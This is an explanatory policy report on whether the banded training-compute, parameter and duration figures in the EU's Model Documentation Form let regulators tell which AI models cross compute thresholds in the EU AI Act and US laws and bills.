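# Whether banded reporting of training compute, duration and model size still supports threshold-based AI regulation

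## What do developers report, how precisely, and which legal thresholds depend on it?

Several laws on artificial intelligence apply only to models whose training took more than a fixed amount of computation. The developer knows, at least roughly, how much computation it used. The European Union's AI regulator can ask for that figure, regulators in the member states get a range, and a company that builds a product on the model gets no compute figure. How much this matters depends on who relies on the ranges and for which legal threshold.

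The AI models at issue are very large mathematical functions with adjustable numbers called parameters. During training, computers run the function on a great deal of data and repeatedly adjust the parameters to improve the outputs. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations this takes, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), each of which is roughly one addition or multiplication. The totals are so large that they are written as powers of ten, such as 10^25 (a one followed by 25 zeros) and 10^26 (ten times as much).

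Training compute can be estimated from other figures that developers report. For the most common design of large language model, it is about six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens (word fragments) in the training data. In an example from the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a model with 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion training tokens comes to about 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP. Compute can also be estimated from the hardware, by multiplying the number of chips by the seconds they ran, their peak speed, and the share of that peak they reached. An image model in the same guidelines used 200,000 chip-hours at half of a peak speed of 300 trillion operations a second, which makes about 10^23 FLOP. Training time alone is therefore a poor guide to compute, since two months on 100,000 chips uses a hundred times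 as much compute as two months on 1,000 of the same chips.

Lawmakers care about what a model can do, and they use compute as a stand-in for that. The Commission considered listing the capabilities and tasks that make a model "general-purpose" and concluded that no precise list was feasible. Compute is more practical because it combines model size and data size into one number that developers can estimate fairly easily. They can do this before training starts, since they have to reserve the chips in advance. The Commission still calls compute "an imperfect proxy for generality and capabilities", and it has become a weaker indicator of both as training methods have become more efficient.

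### The Model Documentation Form

The EU's AI Act obliges developers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation. Many of the details are in the EU's *General Purpose AI Code of Practice, Transparency Chapter* (2025), a voluntary code that developers can sign to show that they comply. Its appendix is the *Model Documentation Form*, published in July 2025. Signatories may use another layout but must document at least the same information.

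The form has three columns of tick-boxes, one for each recipient. The AI Office is the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models. National competent authorities are the member states' regulators, mainly concerned here with high-risk AI systems that one company builds on another company's model. Downstream providers are the companies that build such systems.

| Item | AI Office | National authorities | Downstream providers |
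|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | At least two significant figures | One of eight bands | The same eight bands |
| Training compute | At least two significant figures | "Up to its order of magnitude" | Nothing |
| Training time | Wall-clock days and hardware days, each to at least one significant figure | Under 1 month, 1–3 months, 3–6 months, or over 6 months | Nothing |
| Size of the data | At least two significant figures | At least one significant figure | Nothing |
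| Energy used in training | At least two significant figures | At least two significant figures | Nothing |
| Compute for a benchmark task after training | At least two significant figures | At least two significant figures | Nothing |

A band is a range that a developer reports in place of an exact number. The eight parameter bands are 1 to 500 million, 500 million to 5 billion, 5 to 15 billion, 15 to 50 billion, 50 to 100 billion, 100 to 500 billion, 500 billion to 1 trillion, and more than 1 trillion. The last band has no upper limit, so it covers both a model of 1.1 trillion parameters and one of 20 trillion. The training duration band "more than 6 months" also has no upper limit.

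These quantities range over many powers of ten, so a band's width is best measured as a ratio, here in log10 units. One unit is a factor of ten, and a doubling is about 0.30 units. The parameter bands are uneven on this scale. The band from 500 million to 5 billion spans a full unit, the band from 100 to 500 billion spans 0.70, and the bands from 50 to 100 billion and from 500 billion to 1 trillion span 0.30 each. None of the edges falls on one billion parameters, the size that a recital of the AI Act treats as a sign of generality. A national authority that reads "500 million to 5 billion" can't tell whether the model is above or below that size.

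The compute entry is the one that bears directly on the law, but the form gives only an example (10^24 FLOP) and no rounding rule. If developers round down to a power of ten, "10^25" means anything from 10^25 up to 10^26, a decade band whose lower edge is the EU's main threshold. A band with an edge on the threshold is called an aligned band, because all the values inside it fall on the same side of the threshold. If developers instead round to the nearest power of ten, a model trained with 6 × 10^24 FLOP, well under the threshold, would also be reported as 10^25.

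Besides the coarse ranges, national authorities get the training energy to the same precision as the AI Office, and the data size to one significant figure. Both help in estimating training compute, and the energy figure is a good guide for anyone who knows how many operations the hardware performs per unit of electricity. A developer may enter "N/A" for energy if its hardware or computing supplier withholds critical information.

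Developers give downstream providers their part of the form proactively, but they give authorities theirs only on request. A national authority must go through the AI Office, which then asks the developer. Each request must state its legal basis and purpose, and cover only items strictly necessary for the task. A national authority therefore has only the entries it has requested on particular models, not a running table of every model on the market. Someone would have to collect the banded entries before they could be analysed statistically.

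Developers don't have to make the documentation public. The AI Act's confidentiality rules cover whatever the authorities obtain, and the Code only encourages signatories to consider publishing some of the documentation. Developers must publish only a contact address for requests and, under a separate duty, a summary of the training content.

A developer keeps the underlying exact figure and the calculation that produced it, or gives them to one authority. Signatories must update their documentation as the model changes and keep earlier versions until ten years after the model's release. Developers of free and open-source models are exempt from the documentation duty unless the model counts as one with systemic risk.

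### The legal lines

A threshold here is a fixed value above which a legal duty or presumption applies. Most thresholds that lawmakers have adopted or proposed are powers of ten.

| Rule | Line | What happens above it | Standing |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU guidelines, general-purpose models | More than 10^23 FLOP, if the model generates language, or images or video from text | The model normally counts as general-purpose, with documentation and copyright duties | Commission's interpretation, not binding |
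| EU AI Act, Article 51 | More than 10^25 FLOP | Presumption of high-impact capabilities, with duties on evaluation, incidents and security | Law |
| EU guidelines, modified models | More than a third of the original model's training compute | The company that modified the model takes on a provider's duties | Commission's interpretation, not binding |
| California, SB 53 | More than 10^26 operations | Disclosure of risk-management practices | Law |
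| New York, RAISE Act | More than 10^26 operations | Similar to California | Law |
| FRONTIER Act | More than 10^26 operations | Federal transparency and audit duties for larger developers | Bill in Congress |
| Anthropic's framework | More than 10^25 FLOP, plus a revenue or spending test | Testing, publication and outside evaluation | Proposal |

The EU's two compute thresholds have different legal weight. The 10^25 FLOP threshold is in the Act itself, while 10^23 comes from the guidelines and is only an indication that a model is general-purpose. A model that only transcribes speech isn't general-purpose even at 10^24 FLOP. A developer whose model is above 10^25 may still argue that it, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk, and the Commission may designate a model below 10^25 as posing systemic risk if it has equivalent capabilities or impact. The Commission can also change the 10^25 threshold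 through secondary legislation.

The Commission based its 10^23 FLOP threshold on the compute developers typically use to train a model with about a billion parameters, but its own examples show that size and compute are only loosely related. One language model with 600 million parameters took 1.3 × 10^23 FLOP to train, which is above the threshold, while another with 3.8 billion parameters took 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP, which is below it. Both would fall in the same parameter band on the form, so a downstream provider who sees only that band could not tell which model is above the threshold.

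Withholding the original training compute from downstream companies makes the one-third rule stricter for them. Under that rule, a company that retrains somebody else's model becomes a provider in its own right if the retraining uses more than a third of the original training compute. The form doesn't give downstream providers that figure. Where a company can neither be expected to know the figure nor estimate it, the European Commission substitutes a fixed threshold: a third of 10^25 FLOP if the original model has systemic risk, and a third of 10^23 FLOP if it doesn't. For example, if the original model used 5 × 10^25 FLOP, a company that knows this can use up to about 1.7 × 10^25 FLOP before becoming a provider, while one that can't know or estimate it can use only about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, a fifth as much.

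In the United States, the states acted before the federal government. California's SB 53 lets developers design their own risk practices, requires them to disclose the evidence behind those practices, and lets government bodies verify their claims. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi et al., 2026), a study of how to implement the law, says it has already inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois. The Illinois law is SB 315. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), found that the more ambitious state bills failed and that those that passed mostly mirror existing industry practice.

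A bill in Congress uses the same compute threshold. The US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) covers models trained with more than 10^26 "integer or floating-point operations", counting later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as the original training run. Its main duties fall on developers that also meet a financial test, such as spending $1 billion on AI development over three years and having more than $50 million in revenue. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a legislative tracking page, lists three Republican and three Democratic sponsors and shows that the bill was sent to committee on 23 July 2026.

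Under the bill, the official in charge could raise the compute threshold by regulation but could not lower it. The official would have to consider advances in algorithmic efficiency, but these let a developer reach a given capability with less compute, which would be a reason to lower the threshold.

The most disputed figure is the lower federal one. In June 2026, Anthropic (2026) published a policy framework that would cover developers of models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP if they also earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. Anthropic had been showing lawmakers a draft bill, which leaked in October. A spokesperson told reporters that the bill "represents the proposals" of the June framework, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026).

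David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, attacked the threshold almost immediately. He wrote that the draft would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley", in a post quoted in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). On 30 November he criticised it again. According to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026), he said the threshold was about a hundred times below the leading models, which he put at roughly 10^27 FLOP, and argued that rich laboratories would absorb compliance costs more easily than small ones.

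This seems a fair objection to 10^25 on its own. It is weaker against the June framework, which doesn't cover a start-up that trains a 10^25 model but has neither the required revenue nor the required research budget. If the bill keeps that second test, Sacks's worry depends on the word "eventually". His 10^27 figure is also hard to check, because it is an outside estimate for models whose exact records the public can't see.

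A lower threshold doesn't make a law tougher, either. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, judged the leaked draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act because the draft sets no standards for outside evaluators and makes it very hard to block a dangerous model. Both federal texts would override the frontier-AI laws of California, New York and Illinois, replacing the state thresholds with a single federal one of 10^26 or 10^25, depending on which text was enacted. Anthropic has since said it will revise its draft's wording on overriding state laws.

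### Notification and enforcement in the EU

The EU's 10^25 threshold doesn't depend on the documentation form. Under Article 52 of the AI Act, a developer whose model meets the threshold must tell the Commission without delay, and within two weeks at most. Developers are supposed to estimate total training compute before the large training run begins, and if the estimate is above the threshold, the two weeks start then. If the estimate is lower, they have to keep tracking compute, because later fine-tuning adds to the total and can push a model over the threshold after release.

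The notification contains the compute estimate in FLOP, to two significant figures, with a description of the method. The guidelines allow a 30 per cent margin of error. The notification is therefore a crossing flag (a separate report of whether a value exceeds the threshold) that also includes the value. A developer may use the same notification to argue that its model poses no systemic risk, but the duties apply while the Commission considers the argument.

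The system is weakest when a developer sends no notification, because outsiders cannot tell whether its model is below the threshold or the developer is breaking the law. The Commission has had real means of finding out only since 2 August 2026, when its enforcement powers began, as Euronews reported in *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?* (2026). It can now demand information, evaluate models itself, order a developer to reduce risks or recall a model, and impose fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

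Only the Commission has these powers. The national authorities, which see the bands, don't enforce model developers' duties, and the guidelines on notification don't provide for sending them a copy.

### Who reads what

The AI Office can obtain a model's training compute, parameter count and data size to two significant figures, along with the method used to calculate the compute, and it can request more information. It therefore doesn't use bands to decide whether a model is above 10^25 FLOP. Its concern is whether the developer calculated compute honestly and notified the office on time.

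A national authority has the bands, plus more precise figures on energy and data, for the models it has had reason to ask about. It usually asks while examining a product such as hiring software or a medical device, because it wants to know what sort of model the product uses. If it suspects that a developer failed to make a required notification, its own records show training compute only as a power of ten, with unclear rounding, and it would have to refer the matter to the AI Office.

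The public, including academic researchers, journalists and rival companies, sees no part of the form. The AI Act requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk, but this only roughly shows which models crossed the compute threshold. The list also includes models that the Commission designated on other grounds, and it omits those whose developers successfully argued against inclusion. For more precise information, outsiders depend on what developers choose to release and on their own estimates from parameter counts, data sizes and hardware.

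## How accurate is a training-compute figure before it is banded?

Developers and outsiders estimate training compute with the same two formulas. A developer can take the inputs from its own logs, while an outsider has to guess some of them. The developer's figure is still an estimate, and the size of its error determines how many digits are worth asking for.

### The two formulas

In the annex to its guidelines, the European Commission writes the hardware method as the product of chips, seconds, peak speed and utilisation (the share of peak speed achieved):

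C = N × L × H × U

One of the Commission's examples is a language model trained for 370,000 chip-hours on Nvidia H100s, which have a peak speed of 989 trillion operations a second. At 50 per cent utilisation, its training compute is about 6.6 × 10^23 FLOP (370,000 × 3,600 × 9.89 × 10^14 × 0.5).

The main uncertainty is utilisation. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), an outside study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, puts it between 20 and 60 per cent for language models, since chips often wait for data or for earlier steps to finish. The 50 per cent in the example is the Commission's assumption. At 20 per cent the same model would come to 2.6 × 10^23 FLOP, and at 60 per cent to 7.9 × 10^23. Usually only the developer can measure utilisation.

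Peak speed can be another source of error, because a chip typically performs twice as many operations a second on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones. The Commission counts every operation equally whatever the format, so anyone who uses the hardware method has to know which format the developer chose.

The architecture method uses parameters (P) and training tokens (D):

C ≈ 6 × P × D

The six is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each training token. Running the model forward to produce an output takes about two, and running it backward to work out the adjustments takes about four. In another of the Commission's examples, a developer trained a model with 2.6 billion parameters on 61 billion tokens, going through them 164 times. That makes about 10 trillion training tokens, and 6 × 2.6 × 10^9 × 10^13 is about 1.6 × 10^23 FLOP. Counting the dataset only once would make the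 estimate 164 times too low.

This formula leaves out some operations whose number grows with the length of the text, but the omission is usually small. For Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, Erben and colleagues compared 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP from the formula with 4.06 × 10^25 from a detailed count, a difference of about 6 per cent.

The formula also assumes a dense model, in which every token passes through every parameter. A mixture-of-experts model sends each token through only a few of its many parallel sub-networks, called experts, so P has to count only the parameters that a token passes through, known as the active parameters. If one parameter in eight is active, using the total makes the estimate eight times too high, an error of 0.9 log10 units. A band for the total number of parameters is therefore little help in estimating the compute of such a model unless the reader also knows the active share.

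### What counts as training compute

The same model can have two correct compute totals because the Commission uses two definitions. To decide whether a model has systemic risk, and for models that do, developers must add up cumulative compute, which generally means all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities. For other models, they count only compute that contributes directly to updating the parameters.

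The Joint Research Centre study, whose recommendations don't bind the Commission, proposed somewhat different rules for cumulative compute.

| Compute spent on | Commission's guidelines | Joint Research Centre study |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | Counts | Counts |
| Generating synthetic data that isn't public | Counts, including discarded samples | Counts only if the data depend on the current state of the model in training |
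| Generating public synthetic data | Doesn't count | Same rule as for private data |
| Training a larger "parent" model whose outputs teach the new one | Doesn't count | Doesn't count, though running the parent during training does |
| Exploratory research and failed experiments | Doesn't count | Doesn't count |
| Earlier models merged into the new one | Counts | Counts, with any shared base model counted once |
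| Building a mixture of experts from existing models | Counts for all of them | Counts only for the largest |

Developers also leave out safety tests and other evaluations, since these don't improve the model. In its list of exclusions, the Commission doesn't mention main training runs that crash and restart from a saved copy. Under its general rule, developers count the steps that contributed to the finished model and presumably leave out those lost in the crash.

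How much the rules matter depends on how a developer trains. Post-training, the further training that turns a raw model into an assistant or teaches it to reason, used to take a small share of training compute. Erben and colleagues put one stage of it at about 1 per cent of pre-training compute for Llama 3 405B, but put all post-training at about 20 per cent of the total budget for the Chinese reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies* estimated that the reasoning training of OpenAI's o1 took under 10 per cent of the pre-training compute of GPT-4o, and found that such training was growing about tenfold every three to five months. Leaving out post-training equal to 10 per cent of pre-training compute lowers the total by only 0.04 log10 units. After one more tenfold increase, post-training would equal pre-training, and leaving it out would halve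 the total, an error of 0.30 units.

Synthetic data can change the total further. In the Commission's example, a developer that generates 100 samples and keeps the best 10 must count the compute for all 100. Generating a token takes about two operations per parameter, and training on it takes six. If the generator is as large as the model in training, each token kept takes 20 operations per parameter to generate and six to train on. Counting the generation makes the compute for that part of the data more than four times as large (an increase of 0.64 orders of magnitude). The difference is larger for AlphaGo Zero, a Go-playing system that learned from games against itself, which by Erben and colleagues' figures used about 5 × 10^13 operations to generate each move and about 10^11 to train on it.

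For combined models, the two sets of rules can produce totals that differ by a factor of ten. Suppose a developer trains ten models with 10^25 FLOP each and joins them into one mixture of experts. The total is 10^26 FLOP under the Commission's rule and 10^25 under the study's. Erben and colleagues argued that joining existing models adds little new capability, but acknowledged that a developer could use their rule to hide compute.

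They also proposed that developers needn't track minor operations in detail if these add up to less than 20 per cent of the total. Any omissions would lower the figure, whereas honest measurement errors can raise or lower it.

### The 30 per cent margin

The Commission lets developers estimate training compute by any method as long as the result is "accurate within an overall error margin of 30% of the reported estimate". The standard is the "providers' best judgement", so a developer that misses the margin in good faith hasn't necessarily broken the rule. The Commission allows the margin partly because developers may have to estimate before training is complete. It expects them to document their assumptions and the uncertainty.

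The margin is a percentage of the reported figure, so a report of 8 × 10^24 FLOP is consistent with a true value anywhere from 5.6 × 10^24 to 1.04 × 10^25. A model with a reported figure between about 7.7 × 10^24 and 1.43 × 10^25 could be on either side of the EU's 10^25 threshold.

Putting the errors on one scale shows which of them matter.

| Source of uncertainty | Size in log10 units | As a factor |
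|---|---|---|
| Rounding to two significant figures | At most 0.02 | 1.05 |
| 30 per cent margin | 0.11 upward, 0.15 downward | 1.3 upward, 1.4 downward |
| Average gap between the two estimation methods | 0.15 | 1.4 |
| Rounding to one significant figure | At most 0.18 | 1.5 |
| Decade band, standard deviation | 0.29 | 1.9 |
| Decade band, full width | 1.00 | 10 |

The standard deviation for the decade band assumes that true values are spread evenly within it on the log scale. If the developer's error is also spread evenly across the 30 per cent margin, its standard deviation is about 0.08 units, and the band's is nearly four times as large. Combining the two gives 0.30, barely more than the band alone. For a national authority that sees only the power of ten, nearly all the uncertainty therefore comes from the banding rather than the developer's measurement error.

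Erben and colleagues calculated the average gap between methods from 23 models for which they could compare a hardware estimate with an architecture estimate. They cited earlier work that put the largest gap at a factor of two, but their own sample had a standard deviation of 0.68 around the average of 1.4, which suggests that a few pairs were further apart. These estimates used public information, and a developer with full logs should do better, so 30 per cent seems a realistic margin.

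Two significant figures, the precision that the AI Office gets, therefore seems right. A third would reflect only the error in the estimate. One significant figure would be adequate near the top of a decade, where 8 and 9 are proportionally close, but it is coarsest just above a power of ten, where most of the legal thresholds are. For example, 1.0 × 10^25 and 1.4 × 10^25 would both be rounded to 10^25.

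Even for two significant figures, a regulator should say how to round. The Commission's annex calculates one model's compute as 1.663 × 10^23 FLOP and lists it as 1.6, but it rounds 1.296 up to 1.3. Dropping digits instead of rounding to the nearest figure doubles the largest error to 0.04 orders of magnitude, which is still small. The choice of what to count can matter much more, so a regulator that has two significant figures would learn more from a breakdown of the total than from a third digit.

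### Estimates from outside

In December 2026 Anthropic gave outsiders a rare chance to check their estimates of its training compute. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) wrote that most of the Claude models released that year used under 10^26 FLOP, and that public estimates had typically been too high. Sam McCandlish, another Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged that publishing this had a competitive downside, according to the Chinese news report *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (IT之家, 2026). The figure includes post-training, as backslashN (2026) pointed out on LessWrong in *backslashN's Shortform*. If it leaves out the compute used to generate private synthetic data, the totals under EU rules would be higher.

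Vladimir Nesov, a LessWrong commentator, had guessed that Anthropic initially trained its Opus 4.x models with about 3 × 10^26 FLOP, but he revised this estimate in a reply to backslashN. He had assumed 650 billion active parameters and 120 training tokens per active parameter, which give 6 × 6.5 × 10^11 × 7.8 × 10^13, or about 3.0 × 10^26 FLOP. His revision assumes 450 billion active parameters and 60 tokens per active parameter, which give about 7.3 × 10^25 FLOP. Neither change is implausibly large, but together they cut the estimate to about a quarter. Because he sets the amount of data in proportion to the model's size, overestimating the size by a factor of two would overestimate the compute by a factor of four.

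Anthropic had published a band with only an upper limit. Outsiders can still learn a lot from such a band if their estimates were well above the limit. Suppose an outsider's best guess is 3 × 10^26 FLOP, with normally distributed uncertainty on a log scale and a standard deviation of a factor of two. On learning that the true figure is below 10^26, the outsider should lower the best guess to about 7.5 × 10^25, and the standard deviation shrinks to a factor of about 1.3. If the initial standard deviation were a factor of three, the new best guess would be about 5.6 × 10^25. The size of the revision depends on the outsider's initial uncertainty, but in both cases the band rules out most of what the outsider had thought likely.

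This works only for a model known to be in the band, and Anthropic said "most" without naming the models. Nesov thought Opus 4.5 to 4.8 were probably below 10^26 and the larger Mythos and Fable models could well be above it. For any model below 10^26, a guess of 3 × 10^26 is at least 0.48 units too high, about three times the largest error the Commission allows a developer.

The statement doesn't settle the estimates for the largest models. *My picture of the present in AI*, a LessWrong discussion, contains an estimate of Claude Mythos's training compute based on electric power. It assumes that 300 megawatts can power 200,000 H100 chips, which together perform about 4 × 10^20 8-bit operations a second. Running them for three months at 40 per cent utilisation would give about 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP. The power, the duration and the utilisation are all assumptions. Nesov's first Opus guess seems to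 have been four times too high. If this estimate is too high by the same factor, Mythos used about 3 × 10^26 FLOP, which is still above the American state thresholds.

### Checking a declared figure

Outsiders cannot check Anthropic's figure, and regulators are not much better able to check the figures that developers report to them. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) found that the EU, the United States and the United Kingdom all rely on self-reported compute, and that none has an independent technical means of verifying it.

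Erben and colleagues' main proposal was to make developers report both a hardware estimate and an architecture estimate, and to compare their geometric mean with the threshold. If the estimates differ by a factor of 1.4, the mean is within about 20 per cent of each. The Commission's guidelines require only one estimate, by whichever method the developer prefers. The AI Office could still ask for the inputs to the other estimate, and perhaps make a third from the energy used in training. It has begun to use its powers to request information, and Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates the first formal requests to 24 August 2026.

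Comparing estimates is good for catching mistakes but much weaker against fraud. Honest estimates can differ by a factor of two, so a gap of that size proves little. Erben and colleagues suggested treating a gap of more than a factor of ten as evidence of a breach, which would let a developer falsify one estimate by a large amount without being flagged. A developer that understated its chip-hours and its training tokens by the same proportion would produce two estimates that still agreed.

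Catching a misreported figure requires information from someone other than the developer. Cloud companies' billing records show how many chips a customer rented and for how long, which gives an upper limit on the compute used in a training run. But about three quarters of data centres are outside Europe, developers can split their work between suppliers, and some developers belong to the same company as their cloud supplier. Software can also recognise AI training from its use of power and network capacity. Ansari reports 95 per cent accuracy in cooperative settings, but researchers haven't systematically tested the method against developers who disguise their work.

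Erben and colleagues also suggested investigating models that perform unusually well for their reported compute. This looks less useful after Anthropic's statement. A developer that trains more efficiently than outsiders expect would be suspected despite reporting honestly, while one that trains inefficiently could under-report and look normal.

None of these comparisons helps if a developer declares nothing. For that case, Erben and colleagues proposed requiring cloud companies to identify their largest customers, keeping a register of big computing clusters, and protecting employees who report violations, which EU law already does. Chips that securely counted their own operations would provide stronger evidence, but Ansari cites an estimate that they would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to become widespread enough.

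## Can a banded report show that a model crossed a threshold?

A band shows whether a model crossed a threshold only if all the values in it lie on the same side of the threshold, so the position of the band's edges matters more than its width. A national authority that reads "10^25 to 10^26 FLOP" knows that the developer's figure reached the EU's 10^25 threshold as surely as if it had the exact number. A band from 5 × 10^24 to 5 × 10^25 also spans a factor of ten, but it doesn't show whether the figure reached the threshold, because the threshold falls inside it.

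Even a band aligned with the 10^25 threshold shows only the range that contains the developer's figure. Given the Commission's 30 per cent margin, a model with a figure between 10^25 and about 1.43 × 10^25 may not have crossed the threshold. If figures are spread evenly on a log scale between 10^25 and 10^26, this applies to about 15 per cent of the models in the band, and only the exact figures show which ones.

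The figure may also be based on the narrower of the Commission's two definitions, so a developer that never calculated cumulative compute could enter 10^24 for a model whose cumulative total is above 10^25.

### Two readings of "order of magnitude"

If developers read the form's phrase "up to its order of magnitude" as rounding down, an entry of 10^25 covers 10^25 up to 10^26 FLOP, so the band is aligned with the threshold. If they round to the nearest power of ten on a log scale, the same entry covers about 3.2 × 10^24 to 3.2 × 10^25, because the halfway point between 10^24 and 10^25 is 10^24.5. The threshold then falls inside the band, and models trained with 5 × 10^24 and 2 × 10^25 FLOP get the same entry even though only the larger one is above the threshold.

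Published figures show how often the choice matters. *EngGPT2* (2026) describes a language model whose developers added up the compute of every training stage to check its status under the AI Act, and got 5.7 × 10^22 FLOP. *Apertus* (2025) reports that training an open Swiss model with 70 billion parameters took 6.74 × 10^24 FLOP. The table adds two of the European Commission's unnamed examples and the formula-based figure for Llama 3.1 405B.

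| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | Rounded down | Nearest power | Actual position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EngGPT2 | 5.7 × 10^22 | 10^22 | 10^23 | Below 10^23 |
| Commission's Model A | 7.5 × 10^22 | 10^22 | 10^23 | Below 10^23 |
| Commission's Model D | 1.6 × 10^23 | 10^23 | 10^23 | Above 10^23 |
| Apertus 70B | 6.74 × 10^24 | 10^24 | 10^25 | Below 10^25 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.8 × 10^25 | 10^25 | 10^26 | Above 10^25, below 10^26 |

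Rounding down puts all five models on the correct side of every threshold. Rounding to the nearest power makes EngGPT2 and Model A look the same as Model D, which is over the 10^23 threshold for general-purpose models. It also makes Apertus appear to have reached the EU's systemic-risk threshold, and Llama the 10^26 threshold used in California and New York, though Llama used well under half that much compute. Because lawmakers have mostly chosen powers of ten, rounding down aligns the bands with nearly all of their thresholds, while rounding to the nearest power aligns them with none.

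Official guidance doesn't settle which reading is right, because neither the *Model Documentation Form* nor the annex to the Commission's guidelines has a rounding rule. The wording seems to slightly favour rounding down, because recording a number "up to" its order of magnitude suggests dropping the digits in front of the power of ten. But a developer could also defend rounding to the nearest power.

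National authorities may be able to find out which rule a developer used, because they can request the form's separate field on how compute was measured. A developer might describe its rounding there, or even give the inputs to its calculation, but the form doesn't require either.

An authority that can't find out which reading is correct can still tell whether a model crossed the 10^25 threshold, unless the entry is 10^25 itself. An entry of 10^24 means a figure below 10^25 on both readings, and an entry of 10^26 means one above 3.2 × 10^25. An entry of 10^25 could mean anything from 3.2 × 10^24 to 10^26, so it doesn't show that the model crossed the threshold, even though it looks the most like proof.

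The parameter band that spans the AI Act's one-billion-parameter mark doesn't show which side of it a model falls on. This matters little, because the figure appears only in a recital and the Commission relies on training compute instead.

### Adding and dividing bands

Some legal tests use the sum or ratio of two compute figures, and bands aligned with legal thresholds don't stay aligned when they are added or divided.

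Under the Commission's guidelines, all of a developer's later training counts as part of the same model, however many versions it releases. A company that starts from existing weights must also count the compute used to train them. But if another company retrains a model and becomes its provider, that company's documentation covers only the modification, so an authority that wants the total has to add the figures from two forms.

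Adding two bands means adding their lower edges and adding their upper edges. If the original training and the modification are both in the 10^24 to 10^25 band, the total is between 2 × 10^24 and 2 × 10^25 FLOP, a range that includes the 10^25 threshold. If the two figures are independent and spread evenly on a log scale, the chance that the total exceeds the threshold is about 27 per cent. That chance falls to about 2 per cent if one of the figures is in the 10^23 to 10^24 band instead. If either figure is in the 10^25 band, the total is certainly over the threshold.

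Apertus is close to being a real case. According to *Apertus 1.5* (2026), continued pre-training of the 70-billion-parameter model took 1.5 million GPU-hours (hours of use of one AI chip), on top of about 6 million for the original run. If the chips worked at the same rate, the new stage added about 1.7 × 10^24 FLOP, for a total of about 8.4 × 10^24 before any post-training. Rounded down, both stages and the total would appear as "10^24". An authority that had only the two stage entries could not tell that the sum was below 10^25. Even if a developer calculated the total from exact logs, it would be within the 30 per cent margin of the threshold.

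The EU's one-third rule on modified models depends on the ratio of the compute used for the modification to the compute used to train the original. If the original is in the 10^25 band and the modification is in the 10^24 band, that ratio could be anywhere from 0.01 (10^24 / 10^26) to 1 (10^25 / 10^25), so the bands don't show whether it exceeds one third.

The chance that the modification exceeds one third of the original can be calculated by assuming that both figures are spread evenly on a log scale. If u is how far the original is through its decade, from 0 to 1, and v is the same measure for the modification, the log of their ratio is v − u − 1. The log of one third is −0.477, so the modification is over the limit when v − u is more than 0.523. These pairs of u and v form a triangle with an area of 0.477² / 2, so the chance is about 0.11. The other combinations can be calculated in the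 same way.

| Band of the modification | Ratio to the original | Chance that it exceeds one third |
|---|---|---|
| Higher than the original's | Above 1 | 100% |
| Same as the original's | 0.1 to 10 | 86% |
| One decade lower | 0.01 to 1 | 11% |
| Two or more decades lower | Below 0.1 | 0% |

These results hold for either reading of "order of magnitude", provided both developers use the same one. The limit moves with the original model's compute, so no choice of band edges would resolve the middle two rows. Resolving them would require a separate yes-or-no answer or more precise figures.

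Token counts can do much better. The Commission chose a relative limit because training compute is roughly proportional to parameters times data. When a company retrains a whole model in the ordinary way, the number of parameters is the same on both sides and cancels out:

(6 × P × D_new) / (6 × P × D_original) = D_new / D_original

If the original developer entered 2 × 10^13 tokens and the modifying company 3 × 10^12, each to one significant figure, the true values are between 1.5 and 2.5 × 10^13 and between 2.5 and 3.5 × 10^12. The ratio is then between 0.10 and 0.23, safely under a third. The two companies' compute bands might well not have settled whether it was. Comparing token counts instead of compute fails if one company trained on its data several times, or if much of the compute went into something other than training on a fixed dataset.

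When the original model's compute is unknown, a fixed limit replaces the ratio. For models with systemic risk, this limit is about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. If compute is rounded to the nearest power of ten, two bands meet at 3.2 × 10^24, which happens to be within 5 per cent of the limit. A banded report would therefore show in almost every case whether compute exceeded the limit, although the same rounding works badly for the main EU threshold. If compute is rounded down instead, the limit falls near the middle of a band on a logarithmic scale, and a report in that band would not show whether compute exceeded it.

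### When the threshold moves

A band aligned with the 10^25 threshold when a developer fills in the form may not stay aligned, because the Commission can move the threshold. Bertuzzi (2025), a reporter at the regulatory news service MLex, wrote that the Commission planned to brief EU countries on an update in September 2025. France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to ease the burden on their companies, and experts including the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio also supported a revision. The following April, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that the Commission still hadn't committed to a revision, although tens of models were expected to pass 10^25 in the coming months.

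If developers round down, banded reports would still show which models were above the threshold if it rose to 10^26, because 10^26 is also the edge of a band. A smaller increase would put the threshold inside the 10^25 band. Assuming the models in that band are spread evenly on a log scale, about half would be above a threshold of 3 × 10^25, and about 30 per cent would be above one of 5 × 10^25. An authority could not tell from the reports it already had which models these were, and would have to go back to the developers, who keep the exact records.

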